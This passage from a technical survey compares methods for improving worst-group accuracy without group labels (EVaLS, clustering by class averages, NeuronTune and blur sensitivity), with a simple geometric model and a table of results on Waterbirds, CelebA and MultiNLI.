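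Working without group labels has an advantage when there are several spurious features, because methods that use group labels correct only for the features that someone has labelled. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 79.6% for Deep Feature Reweighting and 73.1% for group DRO.

### Clusters, neurons and blurred images

Three recent methods use other signs in a trained network to find minority examples. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an example as a minority example if its representation is closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own.

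A simple model shows when this works. Let the core value be the label, +1 or −1, and let the spurious value be +B or −B, agreeing in sign with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The average of the positive class is then (1, (2λ − 1)B), and that of the negative class is the same with both signs reversed. A positive minority example lies at (1, −B). It is closer to the wrong average if

(2λ − 1) · B² > 1.

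At λ = 0.95, B² must exceed 1.11, the same condition under which further imbalanced training pushes old minority examples towards the wrong class. If the spurious feature is weaker, the method finds no minority examples, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge.

After splitting a class in two, the method averages the two parts with equal weight, which gives the centre the class would have in balanced data. It then learns to rescale each entry of the representation so that examples move towards this centre, which shrinks the entries that vary with the background. Finally, it retrains the last layer on equal numbers from the two parts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.9% with rescaling alone, 86.9% with equal sampling alone, and 91.4% with both. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group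 DRO.

For each class, *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares the median activation of each neuron, meaning each entry of φ(x), on held-out images the network misclassifies with its median on those it classifies correctly. If the median is higher on the misclassified images, the neuron probably contributes to the mistakes. *NeuronTune* sets these neurons to zero and retrains the last layer on class-balanced data. Accuracy on the worst group of CelebA was 83.1%, compared with 53.9% for the same retraining with no neurons removed.

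The flagged neurons have to be set to exactly zero. In a version that also used validation images for retraining, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.3% when they were set to zero but 71.5% when they kept a fifth of their activation, probably because the last layer can make up for a weaker signal with a larger weight. The neurons also have to be chosen using data the network was not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues chose them using training data, worst-group accuracy was only 58.5% on CelebA and 42.0% on MultiNLI, probably because the network had memorised many of its minority examples and so made few informative mistakes.

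The third method uses memorisation. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) blurs each training image and checks whether the fully trained network's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group. The evidence comes from one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur. Blurring destroys the details of a bird but leaves the colours of a forest or lake, so the test may work only when the spurious feature is coarser than the core one.

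### How the methods compare

The table gives worst-group accuracies. The results for ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO come from Liu and colleagues. The table omits CivilComments because its figures are not comparable across papers. For Deep Feature Reweighting, Ghaznavi and colleagues list 70.1% and Zheng and colleagues list 81.8%.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
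|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Liu and colleagues | validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| EVaLS, Ghaznavi and colleagues | none | 88.4% | 85.3% | – |
| EVaLS tuned on true groups, Ghaznavi and colleagues | validation | 89.4% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| Clustering, Li and colleagues | none | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| Neuron correction, Zheng and colleagues | none | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
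| Neuron correction with retraining on validation images, Zheng and colleagues | none | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| Blurring, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* | none | 80.8% | – | – |
| Group DRO, Liu and colleagues | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The EVaLS results are averaged over three runs, the neuron correction results over five, and the clustering results over ten. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice as needing no group labels for validation, which understates the advance their own method makes.

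Several label-free methods match group DRO on Waterbirds, but this result overstates how well they work without group labels. EVaLS, clustering and neuron correction don't see the labels, but they all use validation images, and creating the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set required group labels. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set is about as imbalanced as its training set. On CelebA, the label-free methods come within 2 to 6 points of group DRO, far above ERM. On MultiNLI, they close only about half of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

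Without any group labels, there is also no way to check whether a method has worked, a problem Lahoti and colleagues raise about their own method. A small labelled sample may be enough. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it still reached 86.9%, but with half as many images it fell to 76.0%.
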